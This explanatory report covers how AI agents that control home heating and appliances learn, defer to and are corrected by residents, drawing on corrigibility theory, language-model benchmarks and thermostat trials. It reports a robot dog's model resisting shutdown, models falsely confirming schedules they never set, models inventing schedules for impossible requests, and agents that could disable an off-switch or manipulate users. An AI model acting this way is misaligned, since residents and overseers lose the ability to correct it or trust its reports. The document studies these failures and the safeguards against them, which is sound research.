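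If the agent can explain the fault and the resident can check it, she'll agree, and asking is worth 4 again. But explaining and checking it may not be possible on a small screen at two in the morning. An agent with faulty information can also reason the same way. If its model is as faulty as the RL agent's in Indiana, it could override people based on knowledge it wrongly thinks it has.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather information from them, and then decide. For example, a heating agent could lock the dial for an hour, watch whether anyone plugged in an electric heater, and then choose the temperature.

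#### Deference that ends

An agent that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. Suppose the heating agent initially estimates a 20% chance of harm, and after a winter of approvals its estimate falls to 4%. If the resident errs 10% of the time, this estimate is below the threshold for deferring, so the agent stops asking.

If the estimate is right, this is what the resident should want, since her mistaken answers to further questions would introduce more errors than the questions would prevent. But an agent with a faulty model also becomes more confident with experience. It settles on the best explanation the model allows, even if every available explanation is wrong. Preferences also change. If a baby arrives, the agent's confidence is based on what it learned about the household before then.

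Designers could prevent the agent from ever becoming certain of the user's preferences, for instance by having it assume that they drift over time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers could choose starting beliefs that inherently favour deferring to humans, and what happens when agent and human interact repeatedly. Any such measure makes the agent somewhat less useful, because it asks more questions than its evidence seems to justify, but helps protect against errors that the agent can't detect.

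### Correctability as the only goal

A more radical proposal would make corrigibility the agent's only goal, removing the dependence on its estimates of what people want. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Under this proposal, the agent would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and try to keep the person it serves, its *principal*, able to find and fix its mistakes.

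They expect an agent with this goal to have other useful properties. It would be honest, because deception hides mistakes, and would prefer reversible actions, because those are easier to correct. It would obey instructions, because instructions are one way people correct it. Kindness wouldn't follow from the goal, so the agent would care about a cold resident only as far as the principal told it to, or as far as the cold made the principal less able to correct it.

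The two approaches differ most when the agent is confidently wrong. An agent in the off-switch game that wrongly estimates the chance of harm at 1% lowers the heating without asking. A fully corrigible agent with the same false belief might warn that the bill will rise, but it would turn the heating back up when told to, because its obedience doesn't depend on agreeing. This is a large advantage for engineers testing a prototype, because a bug in the agent's predictions could also lead it to expect disaster from being shut down.

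Critics object that some shutdowns are harmful, such as when an insulin pump stops the instant a child presses a button or a heating system stops on a freezing night. Supporters reply that a fully corrigible agent is meant for development under expert supervision, and that the experts could use it to design less obedient systems for everyday use. This reply does not address how those everyday systems should treat corrections from the public.

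Another objection to corrigibility is that it gives power to whoever controls the agent. In Colorado, a perfectly corrigible thermostat that answered to Xcel would have locked out the residents as soon as Xcel told it to. If systems become much more capable, critics fear that a small group could use their obedience to seize control of a country. They'd rather have an agent with good values of its own, which could refuse. But if those values turned out to be wrong, people would still need the agent to be corrigible.

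Critics also doubt that developers can safely train complete deference into AI systems that learn from human writing. People rarely defer completely, so training a system to do so may have unpredictable effects on the rest of its behaviour, and may teach it that it should not be trusted. Supporters accept that robust corrigibility would require new training methods. Experiments on whether language models resist shutdown are relevant to this dispute, though most of the argument is about systems more capable than today's.

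Even an agent that wanted only to be correctable could have a reason to influence its user. A user who drinks every Friday is less able to correct the agent on Friday nights, so getting the user to stop drinking would serve the agent's goal. Under the proposal, such an agent should be very reluctant to change people without their consent, and should raise the matter openly and accept a refusal. To follow that rule, the agent has to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A heating agent would need to make the same distinction before telling a resident how warm the neighbours keep their homes.

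## When the controller is a language model

A resident who types "keep the bill down this week" gives her home's energy agent a goal without setting a comfort band, a weight or a budget for discomfort. An agent built on a large language model can fill in much of what she left out. Because the model learned from human writing, it will probably infer that she doesn't want the freezer switched off or the car left uncharged on a workday. A conventional controller would need a separate constraint for each.

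Goals stated in language arguably make proxy failures less likely. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns objectives that omit something people care about. Designers omit things because they have to turn every concern into a formula, and nobody can think of them all in advance. A language model can allow for stale air even if nobody listed it. Residents can also read and correct a goal written in words, which few of them could do with a reward function.

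A prompt is itself a proxy for the user's intention. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, point out that a task description doesn't fully specify what the user wants. The easiest plan that fits its literal wording can be one the user would have refused. They treat this as the same failure as training an agent on a faulty reward, because in both cases what someone specified differs from what they meant.

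Common sense closes only part of that gap. In the invented house from the section on comfort weights, each degree of warmth costs 1 cent an hour, so keeping the house one degree cooler all week saves \$1.68. Only some residents would accept that trade. The request doesn't settle whether a particular resident would, and the model can only guess from what people in general prefer. Language therefore helps most with omissions that nearly everybody would object to, and least where people differ.

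### One request, step by step

The agent first has to determine what kind of request it has received. "Keep the bill down this week" could be an order or a request for advice. *Multi-Agent Home Energy Management Assistant* (Jung, 2026) describes HEMA, a system that classifies each message four times and takes a majority vote. It then passes the message to an agent that analyses the household's consumption, one that answers general questions or one that controls devices. If the vote is tied, the user gets buttons to choose from. If the vote is clear but wrong, the user isn't asked, so a resident who wanted suggestions might find her thermostat changed.

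An agent can also get the timing wrong at the same point. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* compares its agent, IoTGPT, with an earlier one, SAGE. Fifteen people asked for automations such as making the bedroom comfortable for sleep every night. In the two harder scenarios, SAGE got every participant's request wrong because it treated standing rules as commands to carry out at once.

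Next, IoTGPT retrieves the list of connected devices, and the model breaks the request into a task for each relevant device, such as lowering the thermostat at night or running the dishwasher after midnight. The model then writes the device commands but leaves blanks for unspecified temperatures and times. IoTGPT doesn't ask the resident to fill each blank, since constant questions would be a burden.

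It fills them from a table of preferences inferred from past use of the devices. The table has separate entries for contexts such as sleeping and exercising, and covers air quality, brightness, humidity, noise, temperature and security, but not cost. It can record that a resident likes a warm bedroom but not how much she would pay for one, and a request about the bill requires that information.

IoTGPT also saves time by reusing the tasks and settings it stored for similar requests. Because it infers the context only from the wording, the same sentence typed in January could retrieve a plan that suited July.

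IoTGPT runs commands on simulated copies of the devices before sending them to the house, and has the model correct any that cause errors. This catches a command to use a mode that the air conditioner doesn't have, but it misses a command to let the bedroom fall to 16 °C, because that causes no error.

A valid command can also have effects that its text doesn't reveal. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the example of an energy-saving rule that turns off a smart plug at night. If a security camera is powered through that plug, the rule also turns off the camera, although neither the rule nor the resident's request mentioned it.

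A language model can tell a resident that it has scheduled an appliance when it hasn't. The model controls a house through *tool calls*, structured instructions that other software carries out. Jonah and colleagues tested one setup in which software had to extract these calls from the model's ordinary text. Half of all runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in this setup, mostly when the request involved a single appliance. In 89% of those single-appliance failures, the model made no tool call but fluently confirmed the schedule, so a resident would have believed that the appliance was set.

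### When two preferences conflict

Suppose a resident who likes a cool, quiet room asks for the bedroom to be made ready for sleep. IoTGPT turns on the air conditioning, which cools the room but makes noise. It doesn't weigh coolness against quiet, because its table of device effects lists the air conditioner's main effect on temperature and omits the noise. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proposes adding side effects to the table. That would reveal the conflict, but the agent would still need information about how much noise this resident accepts for each degree of cooling.

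The paper's user study doesn't test whether IoTGPT can learn such a thing. Participants rated it about 6 out of 7 for adjusting settings to preferences, well above the other two agents, but the preferences weren't their own. The researchers had a language model generate 100 records of device use, derived a preference table from them and explained the table to the participants. The ratings show that IoTGPT can apply a known set of preferences, even after the devices in the house change.

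A more capable model doesn't necessarily stay closer to the request. On 97 test requests, IoTGPT's success rate fell when it ran on some newer models, which the paper attributes to their tendency to add tasks that weren't in the answer key. Depending on the model, between 8% and 22% of requests led to at least one extra command. Some residents would welcome these additions. One of them, the door lock command mentioned in the first section, could be helpful if everyone was home but unwelcome if a resident was still outside.

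### Deadlines, power limits and the cheapest schedule

Jonah and colleagues ran the most informative test of home energy agents. They had five language models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric car charger, using real half-hourly electricity prices from Great Britain. They compared each schedule with the cheapest permitted one, which a conventional optimiser finds in under a second.

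The models handled ordinary requests well. When they could make structured tool calls directly, they scheduled everything requested in at least 97% of runs, and two of them found the optimal schedule every time. The errors were mostly small, though one schedule from Qwen-3 cost more than twice the optimum.

Jonah and colleagues then wrote 13 scenarios in which the cheapest schedule would break a requirement. In some, the car had to be ready before the cheapest hours ended. In others, the house's appliances could draw at most 9 kW in total, so the charger (7.4 kW) and the dishwasher (1.8 kW) couldn't run together. Some requests were impossible, and the right response was to report that. In one scenario, the user asked for overnight charging even though the calendar showed a departure at 05:30.

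Each cell below gives two success rates, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that tells the agent to put hard constraints before cost and to report impossible requests. The overall figure also includes tests with irregular calendars and a failed price lookup.

| Model | Overall | Deadline | Power limit | Impossible request | Conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
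| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 92 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 83 | 33 / 100 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 75 / 92 | 100 / 100 | 17 / 67 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50% | 67 / 58 | 50 / 67 | 50 / 0 | 67 / 0 |

GPT-4o-mini found the optimal schedule in every ordinary run, but when there was a power limit, it broke the limit every time. The schedules that broke the limit cost far less than the best permitted one, so anyone who chose a model by electricity bills alone would have picked one of the least reliable.

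Clearer instructions helped some models and hurt others. With them, Llama-3.3 went from reporting half of the impossible requests to reporting none. Across both prompts, Qwen-3 made up schedules in 7 of its 12 runs on impossible requests, and Llama-3.3 did so in 6 of 12. Each scenario ran only three times per prompt, so the 33% in the last column is a single success. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3 were already old when tested, and newer models may do better.

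The scoring of the conflicting instruction is also debatable. Jonah and colleagues treat the calendar as binding, but the resident may have cancelled her trip and forgotten to delete the entry. An agent that stopped to ask her would presumably have failed the test, because it wouldn't have committed a schedule that met the deadline.

One result is harder to attribute to the scoring. In a scenario with no time to spare, Claude and Gemini both understood the 06:30 deadline well enough to state it correctly, but with both prompts they scheduled the charging to start half an hour too late.

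#### What the model adds to an optimiser

In the seven-day test mentioned in the first section, schedules from the three commercial models cost between £24.63 and £25.00. A schedule from a conventional optimiser using only prices cost £24.62. The optimum was £24.10 when solar output and household demand were included.

The language model, then, is useful for turning a sentence into a precise statement of the appliances, deadlines and limits. Once those are stated, it contributes nothing to finding a cheap schedule. Some earlier systems that Jonah and colleagues review divide the work this way, with a model extracting the requirements from a conversation and an optimiser setting the schedule.

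Giving the agents weather forecasts and estimates of solar output cut costs by about 14 pence a day in overcast weather but raised them by about 15 pence on sunny days. On sunny days, the agents used more of the household's own solar power, even though midday prices were often negative and the household could have been paid to take electricity from the grid.

None of these tests involved heating or cooling, and the requests were simulated. Although an agent could make the car late, its choices didn't affect how warm or cool anyone was, so the results don't show how a language model would trade comfort against the energy bill.

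### Who decides that the agent succeeded

HEMA controls a simulated thermostat. Jung reports that it achieved the user's goal in 91.9% of 295 test conversations. The user wanted information or advice in 225 of the conversations and wanted something done with the devices in the other 70.

A second language model played the users in place of real residents. Its roles ranged from a "confused newcomer" to a "skeptical senior", each with a goal such as scheduling the water heater. A conversation counted as successful if the simulated user signalled within 40 turns that its goal had been met. A third model extracted the measurements from the transcripts, followed by manual checks. All the consumption data came from two weeks in one house.

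A simulated user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the agent ran the house well. Only two of the 70 control conversations failed, and in both the user had asked for a report on the devices. Yet in one of the successful conversations, HEMA set the water heater to start at five in the afternoon, when electricity was most expensive, although cheaper hours were available. A real resident who had asked for a lower bill might also have accepted that schedule and discovered the extra cost only when the bill arrived a month later.

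The vacation scenario shows how hard it is even for an evaluator to determine exactly what a request includes. HEMA sometimes adjusted the pool pump as well as the heating and the water heater. In the results, Jung counts this as an unrequested but reasonable change, which lowers HEMA's accuracy in that scenario to 70.3%. But the scenario's description lists the pump among the devices to set.

Jung acknowledges that simulated users can misjudge how well an agent has done and considers studies with people essential. The simulation still allowed hundreds of long conversations and exposed failures that a single question would have missed.

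### Resisting a shutdown and obeying too readily

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a robot dog whose controlling language model acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. One possible explanation is that the instructions were unclear. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown did reduce the resistance, but they didn't end it in simulation.

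The opposite failure is carrying out an order that does harm. GPT-4o-mini did this in a mild form when it followed the request for overnight charging in every run and left the car unready for the early departure. A heating agent could receive a much worse order. For example, a man who has moved out after a separation but still has the app could tell it to turn off the heating on a January night. A resident might type the same words before a holiday, and common sense about heating won't help the agent distinguish the two orders if it doesn't know who is at home.

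Limits outside the agent's software help with both failures. A separate power switch works even if the model resists shutdown, and a minimum temperature built into the boiler limits the harm anyone with the app can do.

### Limits, approval and explanations

Jonah and colleagues recommend a similar check for appliance schedules. Conventional software would examine every schedule after the model commits it and before any device starts. If a schedule broke a deadline or the power limit, the software would reject it or pass it to an optimiser for repair. They haven't tested this check, but it would stop the half-hour error whatever the model had written about the deadline.

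Like any hard constraint, the check covers only what somebody has written down, and it needs the deadline as a number. If the resident asks for the car to be ready for work and the model translates this as 08:30 when she leaves at 06:30, the software will enforce the wrong time. The check protects her better when the time comes from her calendar or a form she filled in.

A resident who is asked to approve a plan can catch errors that no rule covers, such as running the washing machine at three in the morning when it would wake the baby. IoTGPT lets users review the whole plan once before it runs, instead of asking about each step. The paper acknowledges that this leaves users responsible for spotting unsafe commands. One participant in its study saw SAGE raise the television's volume to 100 and asked for a safeguard. The paper suggests an automatic cap, so that users wouldn't have to check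 for errors that a simple rule can prevent.

SHACR looks for conflicts between a home's automation rules, explains each one and proposes a repair. User approval is built into its architecture. The language model has five purpose-built tools, four of which can only read data. The fifth changes the stored rules, and the model can't use it until the user has approved the specific change. Even then, the model may adjust a rule's trigger, conditions, action or priority but may not delete a rule or a device. The user approves changes to rules before they go into use, but not the actions a running rule takes, such as turning on the heater.

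Approval also requires the system to find the problem. Marghalani and colleagues tested SHACR on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. Of these rules, 88 were involved in a conflict. A language model that read only the text of the rules found 42 of the 88. When it also had a map of how the devices affect one another, such as which plug powers the camera, it found 70, but false alarms rose from 14 to 20. With seven worked examples in the prompt, it found 79 and raised no false alarms, though Marghalani and colleagues consider this result optimistic for real homes.

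After an approved repair, SHACR checks whether the conflict is gone. As the paper describes it, this check looks for a direct contradiction between two rules' actions on a shared device. The rules for the plug and the camera never contradicted each other like this, so the check might report their conflict as resolved even if the camera still loses power.

How well approval protects a resident depends on who gives it and how carefully. A landlord's approval of changes to a tenant's heating does not show that the tenant agrees. As in the off-switch game, asking a person is useful only if the answer reflects what they want, which is doubtful when they have already answered many requests that evening.

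Explanations are supposed to make the answers better informed, but one that the model composes freely can be wrong about what the agent did, as in the example where the deadline was stated correctly but the start was late. SHACR ties its explanations to the chain of devices and rules that causes the conflict, which a user can compare with the actual wiring. An energy agent could likewise describe the commands it has sent instead of the ones it meant to send.

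The figures in an explanation matter as much as the reasons. In Jung's comparison, a language model working directly from raw meter data gave one user an estimate of around \$100 a month in savings, when the data supported \$12.84. Only 53% of that setup's numerical claims were within 5% of the true value, compared with 96% for HEMA, which calculates its figures with separate analysis tools. A resident might accept a cold bedroom to save \$100 a month but not to save \$12.84, so a wrong figure can lead her to approve something she doesn't want.

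## Learning what users want from their choices and corrections

An agent can learn what its user wants without asking her to approve anything, by observing the choices she keeps making, such as turning up the dial, plugging in a heater or leaving a schedule as it is. Methods for learning preferences all treat such behaviour as evidence about an objective the agent doesn't know. The agent updates its estimate of that objective, then acts on the new estimate.

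### One override and one quiet evening

Suppose a user cares either little or much about warmth, and the agent gives the two equal odds. When it lowers the heating on a cold evening, a user who cares little overrides it with probability 0.1 and a user who cares much with probability 0.6. If she does override it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{much} \mid \text{override}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

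If the evening passes without an override, the relevant probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9, and the estimate falls to about 0.31.

To act on this, the agent needs to know how much each outcome matters to the user. Suppose a cooler evening is worth +2 to a user who cares little about warmth, because of the saving, and −3 to one who cares a lot. Lowering the heating is then worthwhile if the probability that the user cares a lot is below 0.4. At equal odds the agent should leave the heating alone, but a single evening without a correction is enough to bring the probability below 0.4.

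How much the agent should infer from the lack of an override depends on whether the user could have made one. If she was asleep, or the utility had locked her thermostat, the probability of an override was zero whatever she wanted, so the estimate should stay at 0.5. If the agent thinks there was an even chance that she was awake, the estimate should fall only to 0.42, which still isn't low enough to justify a cooler house.

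A user who has given up on correcting the agent distorts its estimate more than one who is asleep. Suppose she cares much, but the agent has undone her corrections so often that she now overrides it only 5% of the time. Silence is then slightly more likely from her than from someone who cares little, so it should slightly raise the estimated chance that she cares much. An agent that still assumes a user who cares much would override it 60% of the time will conclude after ten quiet evenings that this chance is about 0.03%.

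Data that thermostats already collect can fix some of this. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, which analysed about 27,000 ecobee thermostats, kept only the manual changes from homes that stayed occupied after the previous change. Half of the occupants made their correction within about 30 minutes, and they were quicker the further the temperature was from what they wanted. An override after five minutes is therefore stronger evidence of discomfort than one after two hours. But only about 60% of the changes increased energy use, so an agent that treats every override as a request to spend more on comfort will often be wrong.

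Thermostats that learn from users' temperature adjustments have been on sale for years. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) calls this feature *setpoint learning* and names the Nest Learning Thermostat and ecobee's eco+ as examples. The aim is to reduce manual changes while keeping users satisfied. Manual changes are easier to measure than satisfaction, so a designer could easily end up measuring only the changes.

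### The written objective as evidence

A designer also makes a choice when she writes an objective, which she picks because it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent treat the written objective as evidence of what she wants, and rely on it only in those situations.

They assume that the objective is a weighted sum of features, such as energy used and degree-hours of cold. Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer really has and $\tilde w$ the ones she wrote down. The chance that she writes $\tilde w$ is

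$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features when the agent optimises $\tilde w$ in the setting she tested, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing objectives. In other words, designers tend to write objectives that led to behaviour they liked in the test. The agent then works backwards:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

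The denominator $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every objective she could have written instead.

The test setting affects how much a designer's choice of objective reveals about her preferences. Suppose she can write a heating objective that ignores damp or one that penalises it, and she tests it in a dry house, where the agent behaves identically under both. Her choice is then no evidence of whether she minds damp. If the odds that she does were even before, they stay even.

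Now suppose the test house has a damp corner, where ignoring damp saves 1 unit of money and causes 1 unit of damp. If she doesn't mind damp and $\beta$ is 1, the probability that she writes an objective ignoring it is 0.73. If she considers a unit of damp three times as bad as the saving is good, that probability is 0.12. An agent given this objective can be 86% sure that she doesn't mind damp, whereas the same objective written for the first house, which had no damp, would be no evidence either way.

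The denominator is hard to compute because the agent has to solve a planning problem for each objective the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a shortcut in which the agent works out how it would behave in the test setting under the written objective, and treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. It can then apply *inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard way to infer a reward from demonstrations.

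#### Planning for the worst interpretation

If the agent maximises the average reward over its guesses about the weight on damp, it chooses the same plan as it would using the average weights, so its uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the agent draw a sample of possible weights and score each step of a plan by the lowest reward that any of them would give.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding the same constant to a feature in every plan can reverse a cautious agent's choice, though it doesn't affect an ordinary optimiser. Of the three reference points tried, the average behaviour in the test setting worked best. An uncertain agent therefore tends towards what its designer has already seen, much like an agent held close to a reference policy.

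"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot's written objective was to reach the target quickly and prefer dirt. About 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the objective literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and had no label for lava. The results were similar when the objective used those numbers directly. Both robots did worse when it used the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because some lava looked like the target.

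The designers in these tests were simulated, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with people to future work. They also acknowledge that the agent can't infer a weight for something its features don't capture, and that their model assumes designers make random errors, while real designers may repeat the same one. Worst-case planning avoids anything unfamiliar, even if it's good, such as what they call "a giant pot of gold". A heating agent tested only in houses without solar panels might leave free electricity unused in a house that has them.

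Later work eases some of this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not come from the same set of rewards the designer chooses from, so she can write a reward with three simple terms while the agent considers rewards with thirty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate objective for each environment and treats each as separate evidence, which is less work than finding one objective that suits every environment. This seems a natural fit for building control, where weights tuned on some buildings can fail on others, though the designer would still have to think of a damp house before she could write an objective for one.

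These methods all infer what the *designer* meant. If a landlord writes an objective that keeps the flats at 18 °C and tests it in those same flats, even perfect inference would recover the landlord's preference for a low heating bill.

### Corrections by hand

A person who pushes a robot arm away from her laptop is correcting the robot while it works. An ordinary controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns the arm to its planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) had the robot treat the push as evidence about what its objective should be.

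The robot imagines how its path would look if it followed the push, and compares the features of the two paths. It then changes its weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\phi_{\text{corrected}} - \phi_{\text{planned}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The rule follows from a model of choice like the designer's above, in which people tend to make corrections that improve the path by their own standards without much effort.

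Suppose the arm is carrying a cup 60 cm above a table and its objective puts no weight on height. A person pushes the arm down until the cup is at 40 cm. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and height in metres, the weight on height goes from 0 to −0.1, and the robot plans the rest of the path lower. In a user study, robots that learned from pushes did their tasks better and took less effort to correct.

One push can change several features at once. If the person also moved the cup 10 cm sideways by accident, the robot will learn a preference about sideways distance that she never meant to express. Similarly, turning a thermostat from 18.5 to 20 °C raises both warmth and the bill, so the rule increases the weight on each. After enough corrections, the agent would act as if the user liked high bills. A designer can prevent this error by not letting the weight on the bill change sign, but has to know which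 errors to rule out.

Timing is also easier with an arm than with a slow-responding house, since the person pushes the arm at the moment it goes wrong.

### Planning to learn

With the methods described so far, the agent waits for evidence of what the person wants. In an assistance game, the agent also considers what its own actions would teach it about the person's objective. The off-switch game was an assistance game with one decision, and an agent that acts over a whole winter has more to gain from learning this way.

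Take the user with equal odds of caring little or much, and a season of 30 evenings. If the agent never lowers the heating, it gains nothing and loses nothing. If it lowers it on the first evening only, it expects to lose 0.5. But suppose it lowers the heating once and continues for the other 29 evenings only if she doesn't override it. Each later evening is then worth 0.3 on average, so the whole plan is worth

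$$-0.5 + 29 \times 0.3 = 8.2$$

This experiment may give a resident one evening she doesn't like. In a fifth of cases, she cares a lot about warmth but happens not to override the agent on the first night. She would then be cold all season unless the agent keeps updating its estimate from later overrides.

Asking is better here because a truthful answer on the first day lets the agent lower the heating for exactly the users who don't mind, which is worth 30 on average. The silent experiment would be the better plan only if her irritation at being asked reduced that value by more than 21.8.

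This is simple arithmetic with two types of user, but with many possible objectives an agent has to plan for every belief it could later hold, and exact solutions quickly become impossible. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made the problem manageable by extending AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. Their network predicts what the human will do next and what reward will follow, and the search uses these predictions to choose an action. They tested it in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a structure without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible structures the person wants. It outperformed assistants trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitating human players, and people working with it needed fewer actions to finish a building.

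An agent's mistakes in Minecraft are easy to undo and learn from, because the user can knock down a misplaced wall and her correction shows fairly clearly where it should have gone. She also cares about the building the whole time she is playing, whereas residents rarely give a heating system that much attention.

### What the user expected to happen

A person may also give the wrong objective because she is mistaken about the machine. Suppose a resident wants a quiet bedroom and tells the agent to keep the heat pump off at night, but the noise comes from a ventilation fan. The agent obeys, so the bedroom gets cold and the noise still keeps her awake.

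Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, assume that a person has expectations about which states the agent will reach or avoid, and that she writes a reward that would satisfy them if the world worked as she believes. They call the reward misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real world breaks one of these expectations.

It can be proved that sometimes no reward produces the right behavior both in the world as a person understands it and in the real world. In one example, one switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the person confuses the two. Any reward that makes sense to her makes the agent press the wrong switch. She can reward only the pressing of a switch, because the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. If she could reward the safe state directly, her confusion would do no harm. This is a reason to let residents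 ask for a quiet bedroom rather than a particular heat pump setting.

Their algorithm needs the written reward, a model of the real world and a model of what the person believes about it. It describes a plan by $x(s)$, roughly the share of time spent in state $s$, so "avoid this" becomes $x(s) = 0$ and "get there" becomes $x(s) > 0$. It then proceeds as follows:

1. In the person's picture of the world, it finds every state that no optimal plan would enter. Any state she wants to avoid must be among these, or she wouldn't have accepted the reward.
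2. It finds every state that all optimal plans pass through. Her goals must be among these.
3. In the real world, it looks for a plan that reaches all the possible goals and enters none of the possibly forbidden states. If there is one, it needs no questions.
4. Otherwise, it finds the plan that falls short by the least, and asks about the states responsible: "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" It updates the lists and tries again.

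Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on small grids in which the person's beliefs were slightly wrong, for instance about where the obstacles were. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which rewarded every possible goal and penalised every possibly forbidden state. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each type.

| Task | Grid | Questions asked | Expectations broken by the simplified inverse reward design |
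|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

Their own algorithm is guaranteed to break none. It took under four minutes on the largest grids, where another method that asks questions could not solve any problem in half an hour.

The comparison gives their method an advantage, though, because the simplified version didn't estimate probabilities, which is the main point of inverse reward design, and couldn't ask questions. Asking questions could account for most of the difference in the table. The answers also came from a program that always had the correct information, and the algorithm had an exact model of the person's false beliefs. An agent in a real house would have to discover those beliefs, for example that the person wrongly blames the heat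 pump for the noise.

### A thermostat that learned what comfort was worth

The most relevant field trial took place in 30 British households in February and March 2015. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, gave each household a thermostat controlled from a tablet, a budget of £100 and an energy price that changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence. The system deducted the cost of heating from the budget each day, and the household kept whatever was left after four weeks. *Save Money or Feel Cozy* (Shann, Alan and colleagues, 2017), by the same five researchers, describes a field experiment with a thermostat that learns heating preferences.

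The thermostats modelled a household's preferred temperature as falling linearly as the price rises. For example, a household might prefer 21 °C at 5 pence and 18 °C at 35 pence. The slope of that line, a drop of 0.1 °C per penny, is the household's trade-off between comfort and money, which designers would otherwise have to guess.

Each of three thermostat designs went to ten households. With the *manual* design, people used four sliders to set the line relating temperature to price. The other two designs learned this line by Bayesian inference from the temperatures people chose and the price at the time, but responded differently to corrections. *Direct learning* treated each press of the "+" button as noisy evidence and moved the setpoint to its new best estimate, so raising it by half a degree sometimes took several presses. *Indirect learning* gave people exactly the temperature they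 asked for, learned from it, and after an hour returned to its own estimate for the current price.

| Average per household | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint changes on the home page | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Changes to the heating schedule | 18.2 | 47.8 | 21.8 |
| Uses of the one-hour "boost" | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Spent from the £100 budget | £55 | £55 | £30 |

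Neither the halving of corrections with learning nor the £25 saving with indirect learning was statistically significant. Households varied greatly, and with ten in each group the trial could have detected only very large effects. Alan and colleagues also found no significant differences in setpoints or indoor temperatures.

The interviews with 26 of the households are more informative. All the participants were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, and they generally felt in control. Some discovered their limits by accident. One woman thought the heating had broken, then saw that the price was 35 pence and raised her lowest setpoint. According to the University of Southampton's *Smart thermostat puts energy money saving at household fingertips* (2016), people were ready to accept a temperature 4 °C lower to save money.

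Two participants complained that the learned temperature was wrong, in both cases because the model accounted only for price. One woman came home to an overheated house, apparently because energy was cheap at the time. Another liked a cooler house at night, whatever it cost. People also wanted heat for showers and less heat while cooking. When somebody turned the heating down because the oven was on, the thermostat could only record that she wanted less warmth at that price.

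Several users of the learning thermostats also wrongly believed that the system was learning their preferred temperature for each time of day. A resident who believes this might turn the heating down at eleven every night to teach it her bedtime. If energy is cheap at eleven, the thermostat instead learns that she wants little heat when energy is cheap. This is the mismatch that Mechergui and Sreedharan describe, and here it comes from the resident's mistaken belief about how the system learns.

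#### Trials since 2025

More recent trials have tested automation more than the learning of individual trade-offs. Nesta's *The future of heat* describes a trial from January to April 2025 in which the system moved setpoints by 1 °C in 58 British homes with heat pumps. The override rate was only 1–2%, and 60% of participants reported no difference in comfort. Some of the others presumably noticed a difference, which would mean that many more people felt the change than corrected it. An agent that learned only from overrides would have missed most of the people who felt it.

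Blonz et al. (2025) evaluated the launch of ecobee's eco+ software in a randomised experiment in North America and found few overrides. They interpret this as willingness to trade some comfort for savings. Random assignment makes the measured effects of the software more credible than in most trials. Their interpretation may well be right, but the experiment doesn't show why a particular person left the thermostat alone. Blonz et al. also warn that automation can make a household less comfortable or lead people to work around it.

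### Where the inference goes wrong

Each method needs a model of how people choose, and an error in that model leads to an error about what they want. In the earlier example, the agent assumes that a user who cares much will override a cold evening with probability 0.6. If she has a baby asleep on her lap most evenings, the true probability might be only 0.2. In that case, after three evenings without an override, the agent puts the chance that she cares much at 8%. The correct figure is 41%, just above the level at which lowering the heating stops being worthwhile.

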